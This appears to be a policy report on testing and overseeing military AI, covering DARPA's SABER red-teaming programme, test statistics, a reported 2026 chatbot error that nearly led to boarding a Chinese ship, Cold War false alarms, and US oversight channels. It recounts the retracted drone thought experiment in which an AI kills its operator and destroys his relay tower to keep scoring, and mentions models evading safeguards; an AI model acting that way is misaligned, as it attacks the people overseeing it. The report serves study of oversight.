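Suppose the weights are equal and the red team begins by halving the vehicle's speed, with *T* at 0.6 and *C* at 0.7. Then *R* is about 1.67 and the target is 2.33. The team could reach the target by cutting time and cost by about 40% without slowing the vehicle further. This would be useful to know because cheap attacks are more likely, but a higher score would not necessarily mean the team had found a worse weakness.

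SABER also leaves out much of what could contribute to a catastrophe. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models, so the results will reveal little about the chatbots and planning tools that the Pentagon is adopting fastest. It tells bidders to assume that the systems operate independently, although DARPA may experiment with swarms. But the Army is already moving towards machines that work together. In October, *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) reported on a trial at Fort Knox of robots that can coordinate their attacks. Improving the tested systems' defences is also outside SABER's scope, though the red team will share what it learns with the systems' operators.

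DARPA has published no results. HigherGov (2026), a site that tracks federal contracts, lists a $3.9 million award to BAE Systems that runs from February 2026 to January 2028, and BidPulsar lists a $4.7 million award to Lockheed Martin. According to SIGNAL Media, the programme begins with four months of planning. If the programme started with these contracts in February 2026 and has kept to its timetable, the four experiments with the ground vehicle fall at the end of June, August and November 2026 and February 2027. Outsiders may never see the details, because the programme is secret and its contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

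### How many tests would be enough?

Suppose an AI tool goes through *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate by setting that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. The Pentagon's limit for the chance of a nuclear explosion in a weapons accident is one in a million. To rule out a failure rate above that limit, testers would need about three million tests without a failure. If one test failed, they would need about 4.7 million in total.

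Testing an AI tool on an archive of real alarms can prove little about its reliability. Even if the tool correctly classified all 999 American missile alarms recorded from 1977 to 1983, its error rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, it would misjudge about three alarms in another seven years with the same number of alarms.

Computers can easily generate three million test cases, but the cases must be independent. Suppose testers take 1,000 radar recordings and make 3,000 variations of each. If results within each group of variations have a correlation of just 0.1, the three million tests are equivalent to only about 10,000 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 0.03%, or about 300 times one in a million.

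### Why tests rarely resemble war

The tests must also represent the conditions in which the tool will operate. In a war, the failure rate under heavy jamming may be the only one that matters. If three million tests without a failure include only 100 under heavy jamming, the upper bound on that rate is 3%.

Adversaries are the main reason that peacetime tests mislead. The 3/*n* formula treats failures as random, but an enemy looks for an input that causes one and uses it repeatedly. A flaw that affects one input in a million could then affect every engagement. An enemy will also save its best deception for the war, so testers cannot include it.

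Users also change, since an analyst who has slept only three hours and fears an incoming strike will not check a recommendation the way a volunteer does on a test range. Testers must also repeat many of the tests for each new model. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has cut the staff of its operational test office, one of SABER's partners.

Testing is still useful, because finding a failure shows testers that the system can fail in that way, no matter how unrepresentative the test was. But people tend to overrate tests that find no failures.

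### Systems that pass separately and fail together

Suppose two rival states each use a tool that recommends how far to raise the alert level when the other side becomes more active. Each tool recommends a response 10% stronger than the activity it detects. A tester who ran recordings through either tool alone would see a small error and might well approve the tool. In a real crisis, however, each tool would react to the other side's latest response. If both states followed the recommendations, after 20 responses, ten from each side, activity would be 1.1^20, or about 6.7, times its original level.

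A single armed force could look for such effects among its own systems, although even 20 systems make 190 pairs. Allies could test their systems together. To include a rival's secret system, testers would have to build a stand-in based partly on their own guesses.

A red team that reviews plans has more freedom than one that tests AI systems, because it can consider how a move will look to a rival without having the rival's software. But it normally works for one command and reviews one plan at a time. If one command sends drones to follow submarines, another practises strikes on mobile launchers and a third improves missile defence, each plan may look reasonable to its own red team. The rival sees all three and may conclude that they are preparations for a first strike.

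## Near misses and accidents

Some failures come to light only when a system is in use. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had written with AI. The incident was a near miss, an event that could have led to disaster if a safeguard or luck had not stopped it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

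### The Chinese ship

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, gives the sequence:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme.
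3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
4. Commanders prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and aircraft took off.
5. Officials took a closer look at the intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

The second use of AI apparently made the error from the first use harder to notice, though it added no new error. Commanders received a document in the usual format, with no sign that its central finding came from a chatbot.

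CNN's story relies on four unnamed people. Two of them described the preparations to board. One of those two and a third person said aircraft were in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, and neither seems to have given a public explanation since. Without an official account, details soon changed in the retelling. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, published the next day, says the analyst discovered the problem.

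Within days, three senior Democratic senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they also cited a strike in Minab, Iran, in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated map data. Livingstone's *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported in March that the strike was a deadly one on a school. The senators wanted to know whether the Pentagon had kept other serious failures quiet. They relied on press reports, so their letter does not corroborate CNN's story. No inspector general appears to have announced an investigation.

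### How close was it?

Biddle (2026) argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept, that the incident could have led to human extinction. He criticizes the technology industry for worrying about vague stories of rogue AI while ignoring a danger that arose under direct human supervision. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but calls the episode "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught the error in time.

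Earlier mistakes suggest that an intelligence error need not lead to war. In 1993 US officials wrongly believed that a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found nothing. In 1999 the United States misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and bombed it, killing three people. Both mistakes caused angry disputes but no fighting, and neither involved a language model.

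China's forces are much stronger now, though, and an armed boarding during a war is more dangerous than an agreed inspection. Biddle is right that a catastrophe would not require a rogue AI, but several more things would have had to go wrong for a boarding to lead to nuclear war. "Merely" also understates the danger. CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, so it matters whether officials always re-examine the intelligence before a boarding or somebody just happened to be suspicious this time. Neither Schuler nor The Maritime Executive settles which it was.

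### False alarms of the Cold War

The best-known near misses come from nuclear warning systems. Two of the three below happened at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America.

| Date | Error | Response | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live computers during software testing | Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
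| 3 and 6 June 1980 | A faulty 46-cent chip put false missile counts into NORAD's messages | Bomber crews started their engines | The counts kept changing, command centres saw different numbers, and the sensors showed nothing |
| 26 September 1983 | A Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for five missile launches | The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm | Petrov doubted that an attack would begin with five missiles, and radar never confirmed one |

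In 1979 and 1980, officers could check the alarms against sensors that did not depend on the faulty computer. The officers who received the ship report had no such quick check because the chatbot had already merged its sources into one finding, and somebody had to go back to the originals. Asking a second chatbot might not have helped, since it could have shared the first one's weaknesses.

The American alarms also led to repairs. NORAD moved its software testing away from the live system, and engineers added checks for corrupted messages.

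Petrov's is the near miss that people cite most often in arguments about AI. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* points out that he improvised, reasoning that a real American attack would be far larger, and calls it "anyone's guess" whether an AI would have done the same. An AI trained on enough satellite images might have recognised the sunlight and never raised the alarm. But Petrov relied on knowledge of American strategy that was not on his screen, and a designer could give an AI the same rule only by anticipating the situation. Petrov's part is easy to exaggerate, because he could not launch anything himself and much of the detail comes from interviews he gave years later.

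### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and no data link to other units that could have corrected them. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system misclassified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

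The Patriot system used in 2003 followed rules that engineers had written and did not learn from data, so it is a precedent for automation more than for modern AI. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in 2005 that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. The task force also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq had made nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would show about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

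Nuclear attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system will produce mostly false alarms. The same is true of intelligence about secret nuclear cargoes. An extraordinary finding therefore needs more checking than an ordinary one, however accurate the software is on average.

### The drone that did not attack its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing and operations at a US Air Force wing in Florida, described to a conference in London a scenario in which a drone's AI earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. In the scenario, the drone killed its operator when he withheld permission to attack and, after developers trained it not to do that, destroyed the tower that relayed his orders. The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published a summary that presented the scenario as a simulation, and the story spread around the world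 in early June. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that it was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied having run any such simulation.

The story illustrates a real problem with training AI to maximize a score, but it is not an incident, so it does not belong in a count of military AI failures.

### From near misses to a probability

Precursor analysis uses near misses to estimate the rate of a disaster that has not happened:

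annual risk = near misses per year × chance that each becomes a disaster

Suppose there have been four near misses in 40 years, or 0.1 a year, and each had a 1% to 5% chance of ending in disaster. The annual risk is then 0.1% to 0.5%. These numbers are invented, and the table shows how much the annual risk depends on the chance that a near miss ends in disaster.

| Chance that a near miss becomes a disaster | Annual risk | Risk over fifty years |
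|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 5% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 20% | 2% | 64% |

The rate of near misses is also uncertain, but less so than the chance that one ends in disaster. Four near misses in 40 years are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.26 a year, a ninefold range. If all four ended safely, the chance of disaster in each could still be as high as 53%. To rule out a chance of 1%, analysts would need 299 near misses without a disaster, which would take about 3,000 years at one every ten years.

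Analysts must also match the probability that an event causes nuclear war to the kind of event they count. First-level American missile alarms averaged about 143 a year from 1977 to 1983. An analyst who counted them all and gave each a 1% chance of causing a nuclear war would predict more than one such war a year.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed precursors at power stations since 1979. Its engineers take an event that really happened, such as a failed pump, and use an event tree to calculate the chance that every remaining safeguard would also have failed. They have plenty of data on pumps and valves. An analyst who tried this with the Chinese ship would have to guess at something like the following:

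| Step | Invented chance |
|---|---|
| Nobody catches the error before the boarding | 30% |
| The boarding leads to an exchange of fire with Chinese forces | 10% |
| The fighting grows into a war | 5% |
| Someone uses nuclear weapons | 2% |

Together these guesses give about one in 33,000. If every guess were three times too low, the answer would be about one in 400, and if every guess were three times too high, it would be about one in 2.7 million. This wide range supports the low rating for rigour that Beard and colleagues gave to extrapolation from near misses.

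Even so, a command could halve the first chance, and therefore the total, by requiring someone to check the original sources before any boarding.

### Why people learn the wrong lesson

A near miss can leave people more confident than before. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, students and NASA staff judged the manager of a spacecraft project. The manager made the same decisions in every version of the story, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed. In another experiment, people operating a simulated Mars rover decided whether to drive it through bad weather. Those who knew that the rover had come through earlier drives unharmed were more willing to take the risk, although everyone had the same figures for the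 danger.

When a check catches a false report, some added confidence in the check is reasonable. Suppose an officer thinks it equally likely that a check catches 50% or 90% of false reports, for an average of 70%. After the check catches one, her average estimate should rise to about 76%. But she has also learned that false reports reach the check, perhaps more often than she had assumed, and that can easily outweigh the small improvement in the estimated catch rate.

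How people describe a near miss also affects what others learn from it. In a 2012 study of decisions about hurricanes and other hazards, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people took fewer precautions after hearing of a disaster that did not happen. When the description included a sign of how close it had come, such as a tree that hit a neighbour's car, the effect weakened or reversed. A commander who hears that officials caught the false report about the ship may relax, but probably not if the description includes the armed aircrew and boarders already on the move because of it. Both descriptions would fit CNN's account. Neither study involved military crises, so the size of the effect in such crises is unknown.

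### Secrecy and under-reporting

The public learned of the ship months later, and only because people talked to reporters. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 stayed secret until the 1990s. Whether a near miss becomes known depends partly on leaks and on whether the country investigates itself in public, so a list of known cases cannot show which armed forces are safest. If outsiders hear of one incident in five, the true rate is five times the apparent one.

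Armed forces have a good reason for some of this secrecy, because an adversary who knows what fooled a system can do it again. But secrecy within a military also stops one command from learning from another. CNN found that military organisations use different AI tools and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Senior officers may know of problems mainly from anecdotes. In August, Defense One (2026) quoted Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, saying he had been "plagued by my own staff hijinks" with AI. No public information connects this remark to the ship, and in the same speech he credited AI with making new kinds of mission possible.

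The Pentagon may also lack the staff to collect such reports. The office that oversees its responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

### What an incident-reporting system would need

One model is the confidential reporting system that NASA has run for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. NASA does not regulate pilots, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

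A military version for AI would need several things that aviation does not:

- It would have to work on classified networks, with a less detailed version that other commands and allies could read.
- The office that runs it should not answer to the people who bought the tool or ordered the operation.
- Staff would have to report errors that they caught, including dull ones, since a false cargo report that nobody acts on has the same cause as one that sends up aircraft.
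- Each record should include the model's exact version, the question, the source documents, the answer, how far the response went and what stopped it.
- Somebody would have to keep a working copy of the model. If the Pentagon replaces models as fast as Hegseth wants, investigators may otherwise have nothing to rerun.

Confidentiality makes people more willing to report but makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. A command could sensibly divide cases as the aviation rule does, protecting an analyst who reports a false finding before anyone acts on it while still fully investigating a strike that kills people.

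Even a good reporting system would miss errors that nobody notices. A command could estimate how many by having independent reviewers check a batch of AI-assisted intelligence reports against the original sources. Suppose staff had reported 20 errors in the batch, the reviewers find 10, and only two appear on both lists. Staff had caught a fifth of the errors that the reviewers found. If they also caught a fifth of all the errors, the batch contains about 100. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to catch the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones.

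## How concerns reach decision-makers in the United States: laws, offices and audits

An incident report or a red team's finding achieves little until it reaches someone who can pay for a repair or take a system out of use. Suppose a civilian intelligence analyst at a US command learns that two tools for checking missile alarms, bought from different companies, run on the same AI model. Each tool does well when tested alone, but a single flaw in the model could make both fail, and she expects officers to rely on them more every year. Her commander agrees but did not buy the tools and cannot replace them.

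The channels open to this fictional analyst are real. For each one, it matters who receives the concern, whether the recipient must respond, and what happens if no one does.

### Long-range analysis

For decades, the Office of Net Assessment was the Pentagon's main office for this kind of analysis. Andrew Marshall ran it from 1973 to 2015. A net assessment compares two rivals over a long period. Analysts study slow trends, areas where the two sides differ in kind, and how each side judges the military balance by its own measures. For missile warning, they might ask what Chinese planners expect American software to do in a crisis, and what those planners would build in response. They could also consider how the combined plans of several commands look to a rival, which a red team working for one command normally cannot do.

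Marshall's office diagnosed problems and generally left the remedies to others. In its best-known study, from 1992, Andrew Krepinevich argued that sensors, computers and precision weapons would transform war mainly for forces that reorganised around them. The Secretary of Defense could ignore such a study without explaining why, and since most of the office's work was secret, few outsiders could tell whether he had. Senator Chuck Grassley complained for years that the office spent too much on contractors and produced too few net assessments.

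Hegseth closed the office in March 2025, moved its staff to other jobs and asked for a plan to rebuild it around his priorities. He restored it in a reduced form that October. By that summer, an analyst who had sent the office a concern in February would have had nobody to ask about it.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside scientists, executives and retired officers, could study a problem in more technical depth, as its task force on the Patriot shootdowns did. But the board took its questions from senior officials, so the analyst would have needed one of them to adopt hers. Nobody had to reply to the board's findings. When a committee that advises the president publishes recommendations, the law gives the president a year to tell Congress what he proposes to do or why he proposes nothing, but this rule does not cover boards that advise a department. Hegseth dismissed the members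 of the Pentagon's advisory boards in April 2025, and the department has since merged the science board into a new body for science, technology and innovation.

The intelligence agencies have cut back their long-range work too. From 1997 the National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends* about every four years. The 2021 edition covered the years to 2040 and named runaway AI and nuclear war among the threats that could damage life across the world. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, as director of national intelligence, closed the group that wrote it. Her office said a draft of the next edition had violated professional standards to promote a political agenda. No new edition seems to have appeared.

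The agencies must still give Congress a threat assessment every year, but it deals mainly with foreign dangers in the near future. The analyst's concern is about American software, so it would not belong there. Net assessment was unusual in examining both the United States and its rivals.

### The AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has since given the Pentagon's leaders a legal duty to look ahead at advanced AI. It did so in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill that nearly always passes. U.S. Congress (2025), in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up the committee by 1 April 2026 and gave it six duties:

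- Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach artificial general intelligence.
- Analyse where AI and the technologies behind it are heading, over several time horizons.
- Assess how adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to build general intelligence.
- Analyse how advanced AI in the department's own networks could affect future commanders.
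- Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with guardrails, ways for people to override it, resource needs and measurable goals.
- Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences against it.

The analyst's concern fits the fourth and fifth duties, although none of the six mentions nuclear weapons. The committee is senior enough to act on it. Its co-chairs are the Deputy Secretary, the department's second-ranking civilian, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the second-ranking officer in the armed forces. The other named members are the second-ranking officers of the services and the National Guard Bureau, the head of the AI office, and the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance. Congress did not name the under secretary for policy, whose staff work on nuclear policy, or anyone from Strategic Command, which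 runs the nuclear forces, but the Secretary can add them.

The committee must meet at least once every three months. By 31 January 2027 the Deputy Secretary must send its findings to the congressional defence committees in unclassified form, with a classified annex if needed, and publish the unclassified part. The committee's legal authority ends on 31 December 2027, which gives it at most 21 months to do work that covers decades.

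Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, calculate that the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due, and note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Busy members might send deputies, who could write a report that satisfies Congress but leaves the hard disagreements for later. Still, they see an opportunity in the committee, because planning for advanced AI otherwise has to compete with every other demand on the same leaders.

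It is unclear from the public record whether the Pentagon set up the committee on time. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public evidence showing whether the committee existed or had met, and none seems to have appeared since. The law does not require the department to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that the department missed the deadline. Stanley, whom the law makes a member as head of the AI office, did not mention the committee in his written statement to Congress in May.

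In a letter of 3 March, Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a staff briefing within 60 days; the letter was published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Such a letter has no legal force, but a senator can raise the matter at hearings or in the next defence bill if the department ignores it. Banks suggested six subjects for the committee, including China's progress, its secret data centres and possible sabotage of American AI. These subjects are reasonable, but a committee that kept to them would not examine whether America's own warning tools share a flaw.

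### The model-assessment team

A nearby section of the same act is more relevant to the analyst's problem. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the department to form a team, under the head of the AI office, to write a common framework for assessing AI models. The team had to exist by 1 June 2026 and must finish the framework by 1 June 2027. The department must then assess all its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

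The alarm tools could escape proper assessment under the law for three reasons. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and a warning centre may have fewer users. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures and security, but it need not cover how two systems built on the same model might fail together. The timetable is also slow for AI. If the Pentagon adopts new models as quickly as Hegseth wants, it will have replaced most of the models it was using when the law passed by the time anyone has to assess them.

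Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about the 500-user threshold, since the most powerful systems may have few users. They welcome the rule, absent from the steering committee's section, that the Secretary must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each stage. But the 30 days run from a stage's completion rather than its deadline, so if the team never finishes its framework, no briefing on it is due and Congress has to notice the missed deadline itself.

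### Approval of autonomous weapons

Officials have more power to stop an autonomous weapon. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretaries for policy and for research must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. The Vice Chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition must approve it again before the armed forces use it in operations. Silence does not count as approval, so an official with an unanswered question can delay the weapon by withholding approval.

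The standard they apply is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not require manual control, according to Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, whom Basumallik and colleagues quote. A person could study the situation, decide to send the weapon, and leave it to operate on its own.

The Deputy Secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Under the 2026 act, the department must notify the defence committees of each waiver in writing within 30 days, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. It must also brief them within 30 days of changing the directive, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the weapons it has approved and deployed. Congress does not have to respond to any of these notices, and a waiver stands if nobody there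 objects. The law does not require a fresh notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected, but Basumallik and colleagues recommend that it should.

The alarm tools make recommendations but do not fire weapons, so this review does not cover them. The House Armed Services Committee's May 2026 draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would extend the policy to AI that supports, recommends or "materially" influences decisions about using force. The new rules would include testing, human involvement and rapid checks after a change to the system. On paper, this would close one of the largest gaps in American oversight of military AI.

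*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by mid-October. The two chambers still had to agree on a text. The House draft gives the department a year after enactment to update its policy. In a memorandum of 5 June, President Trump had already ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. Hegseth must now also review the directive every year. Frequent revision should help the rules keep up with the technology, but it gives the department more chances to loosen them.

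### The operational test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions and can report problems directly to Congress. The department cannot begin full production of a major weapon until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works, though it can go ahead even if the report is unfavourable.

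In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shed staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, counted the authorised civilian posts in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
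| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| All others | 46 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office also oversaw fewer programmes, 173 in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 the year before. GAO attributes the drop to several factors, so the staff cuts do not explain all of it. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* puts the number of posts before the cuts at 126, which would make the fall in staff steeper. Neither source explains why the staffing figures differ.

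In his memo, Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year and said they would improve the "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" of the armed forces. His argument has some merit, because the services run their own tests and a second layer of review takes time. GAO agreed that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

But the officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they now had more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with unrecorded faults. The end of a support contract also cut off access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure rooms made classified programmes harder to oversee. These officers have an interest in a larger office, so their account is not neutral, but they are best placed to know what they no longer check.

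They also raised the concern that the services might choose the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for equipment they expect to prototype or field within about five years, to avoid certain operational tests. This bears directly on AI, because the military could easily acquire software that checks missile alarms by that route or as an ordinary commercial purchase. In either case, the rule about full production might never apply.

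### The responsible-AI office

The analyst could also turn to the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help the rest of the Pentagon apply Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The count Oliverio reported, three filled posts out of ten, comes from GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, and dates from February 2026. At that time, officials knew of 378 uses of AI in the department, or 126 for each person in the division. The armed services do most of the work of applying the rules, but three people can hardly do much to help them.

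EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) describes the rest of GAO's findings. The council where parts of the department discuss such problems did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. The council has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it must meet. As of April 2026, the department had not finished 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan for responsible AI. Officials also thought the division was unlikely to fill its empty posts during a reorganisation.

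GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use of AI each. Four had not identified any operational risks from that use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system's output continuously after deployment. Ten cases are too few to represent the whole department, and most of the answers date from the summer of 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), from an anonymous site that quotes the audit at length, adds that the Marine Corps could not use the responsible-AI tools on classified systems. That is a serious gap if it persists, because missile warning is classified and the department is moving commercial models onto its secret networks.

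The division's parent office has moved down the hierarchy too. Until August 2025, the head of the AI office reported to the Deputy Secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes that arrangement as a sign of the work's higher priority. The office now comes under the under secretary for research and engineering, so a concern must pass through one more official to reach the Deputy Secretary. The meaning of responsible AI has also changed. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy says the department should use models without usage limits that could restrict lawful military applications. Such limits were also the issue in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

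GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, and the department agreed by email. Federal law gives the head of an agency 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about GAO's recommendations, in this case until 12 April 2027, but the Secretary can satisfy the law by describing plans. In an earlier, December 2023 audit of the Pentagon's AI workforce, GAO recommended that the department define who belongs to that workforce. The department expected to finish by March 2027, but as of September 2025 it had given GAO no further information.

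An audit's form also affects whether the department must respond. GAO's report on the test office listed questions for Congress to consider but made no formal recommendations, so the department does not have to reply in writing, even though the cuts there were much larger.

The analyst cannot order an audit from GAO, which works mainly at the request of Congress. Anyone can send GAO a tip, but GAO decides which tips to pursue. A Senate committee requested the audit of responsible AI in 2024, and the audit took two years.

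### Reports from AI companies

The company behind the shared model may know about its weaknesses before the Pentagon does. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes a proposal from October by Senators Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand to make companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million report such problems. The companies would have to disclose who has access to their models, suspected sabotage or theft, and cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt.

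Under the bill, a company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that its information was still accurate. The Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to issue the detailed rules. Gillibrand warned that using powerful AI without guardrails could have "catastrophic consequences", while Banks stressed theft by adversaries.

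If Congress passes the bill, it would create one of the fastest duties to warn in this field, but the Pentagon would learn little from it about errors in use. This is because a company may never see what its model does on a classified network. It would probably not know, for example, that an analyst had put a chatbot's false finding about a Chinese ship into an intelligence report. The House draft of the defence bill addresses these errors with a programme to report, track and correct AI incidents inside the Pentagon. The two proposals would work better together, since Pentagon staff could ask the company about faults they had found.

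### Inspectors general and protected disclosures

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department but reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary. The analyst can complain directly to the inspector general without her commander's permission. However, the inspector general decides whether to investigate, and can decline even when senators request it by letter.

Officials have to respond to an investigation's recommendations. In its evaluation of the AI office, the DoD Inspector General (2024) asked managers to comment by a set date. It marked each recommendation as resolved once managers had agreed on a remedy, and as closed once they had carried it out. If the inspector general finds a particularly serious problem, the Secretary has seven days to pass the report to Congress. The Secretary can also block an investigation on national-security grounds, but Congress must be told.

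This channel depends on the inspector general's independence. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful because Trump had not given Congress the required notice, but did not order the government to reinstate them.

Several laws protect people who raise concerns. Service members may go to an inspector general or a member of Congress, and the department may not punish them for it. Civilian employees have similar protection if they report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". In 2010 a federal appeals court said that the factors for judging such a danger include how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how bad it would be. Of these, only the severity of the harm would support protecting an employee who reports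 a shared flaw that might contribute to a nuclear war in ten years.

As an intelligence analyst, she could also report an "urgent concern" to the inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. If it isn't, she may approach the committees herself, after telling the inspector general and following instructions on how to protect secrets.

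This is the tightest timetable open to an individual, but the definition excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An official who disliked her complaint could say that the choice between two suppliers' tools is such a difference. The deadline also helps only if officials obey it. In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump and Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back because the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the definition. He released it only after a public dispute with Congress.

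She would therefore do better to report specific evidence, such as a test record showing that both tools misread the same alarm, than a general fear about the future, because evidence of a present fault carries more weight under the law. The long-range offices could once take more speculative concerns, but they have shrunk or closed.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of that year's defence act. It covers events, including unlikely ones, that could seriously harm or set back human civilisation across the world. The law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess these events, consult other departments, including Defense, and report to Congress.

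Their first report was due in December 2023. RAND carried out the assessment for them and published it in October 2024. It covers AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes, and treats AI partly as something that could make other catastrophes more likely. The alarm tools fall where AI and nuclear war overlap.

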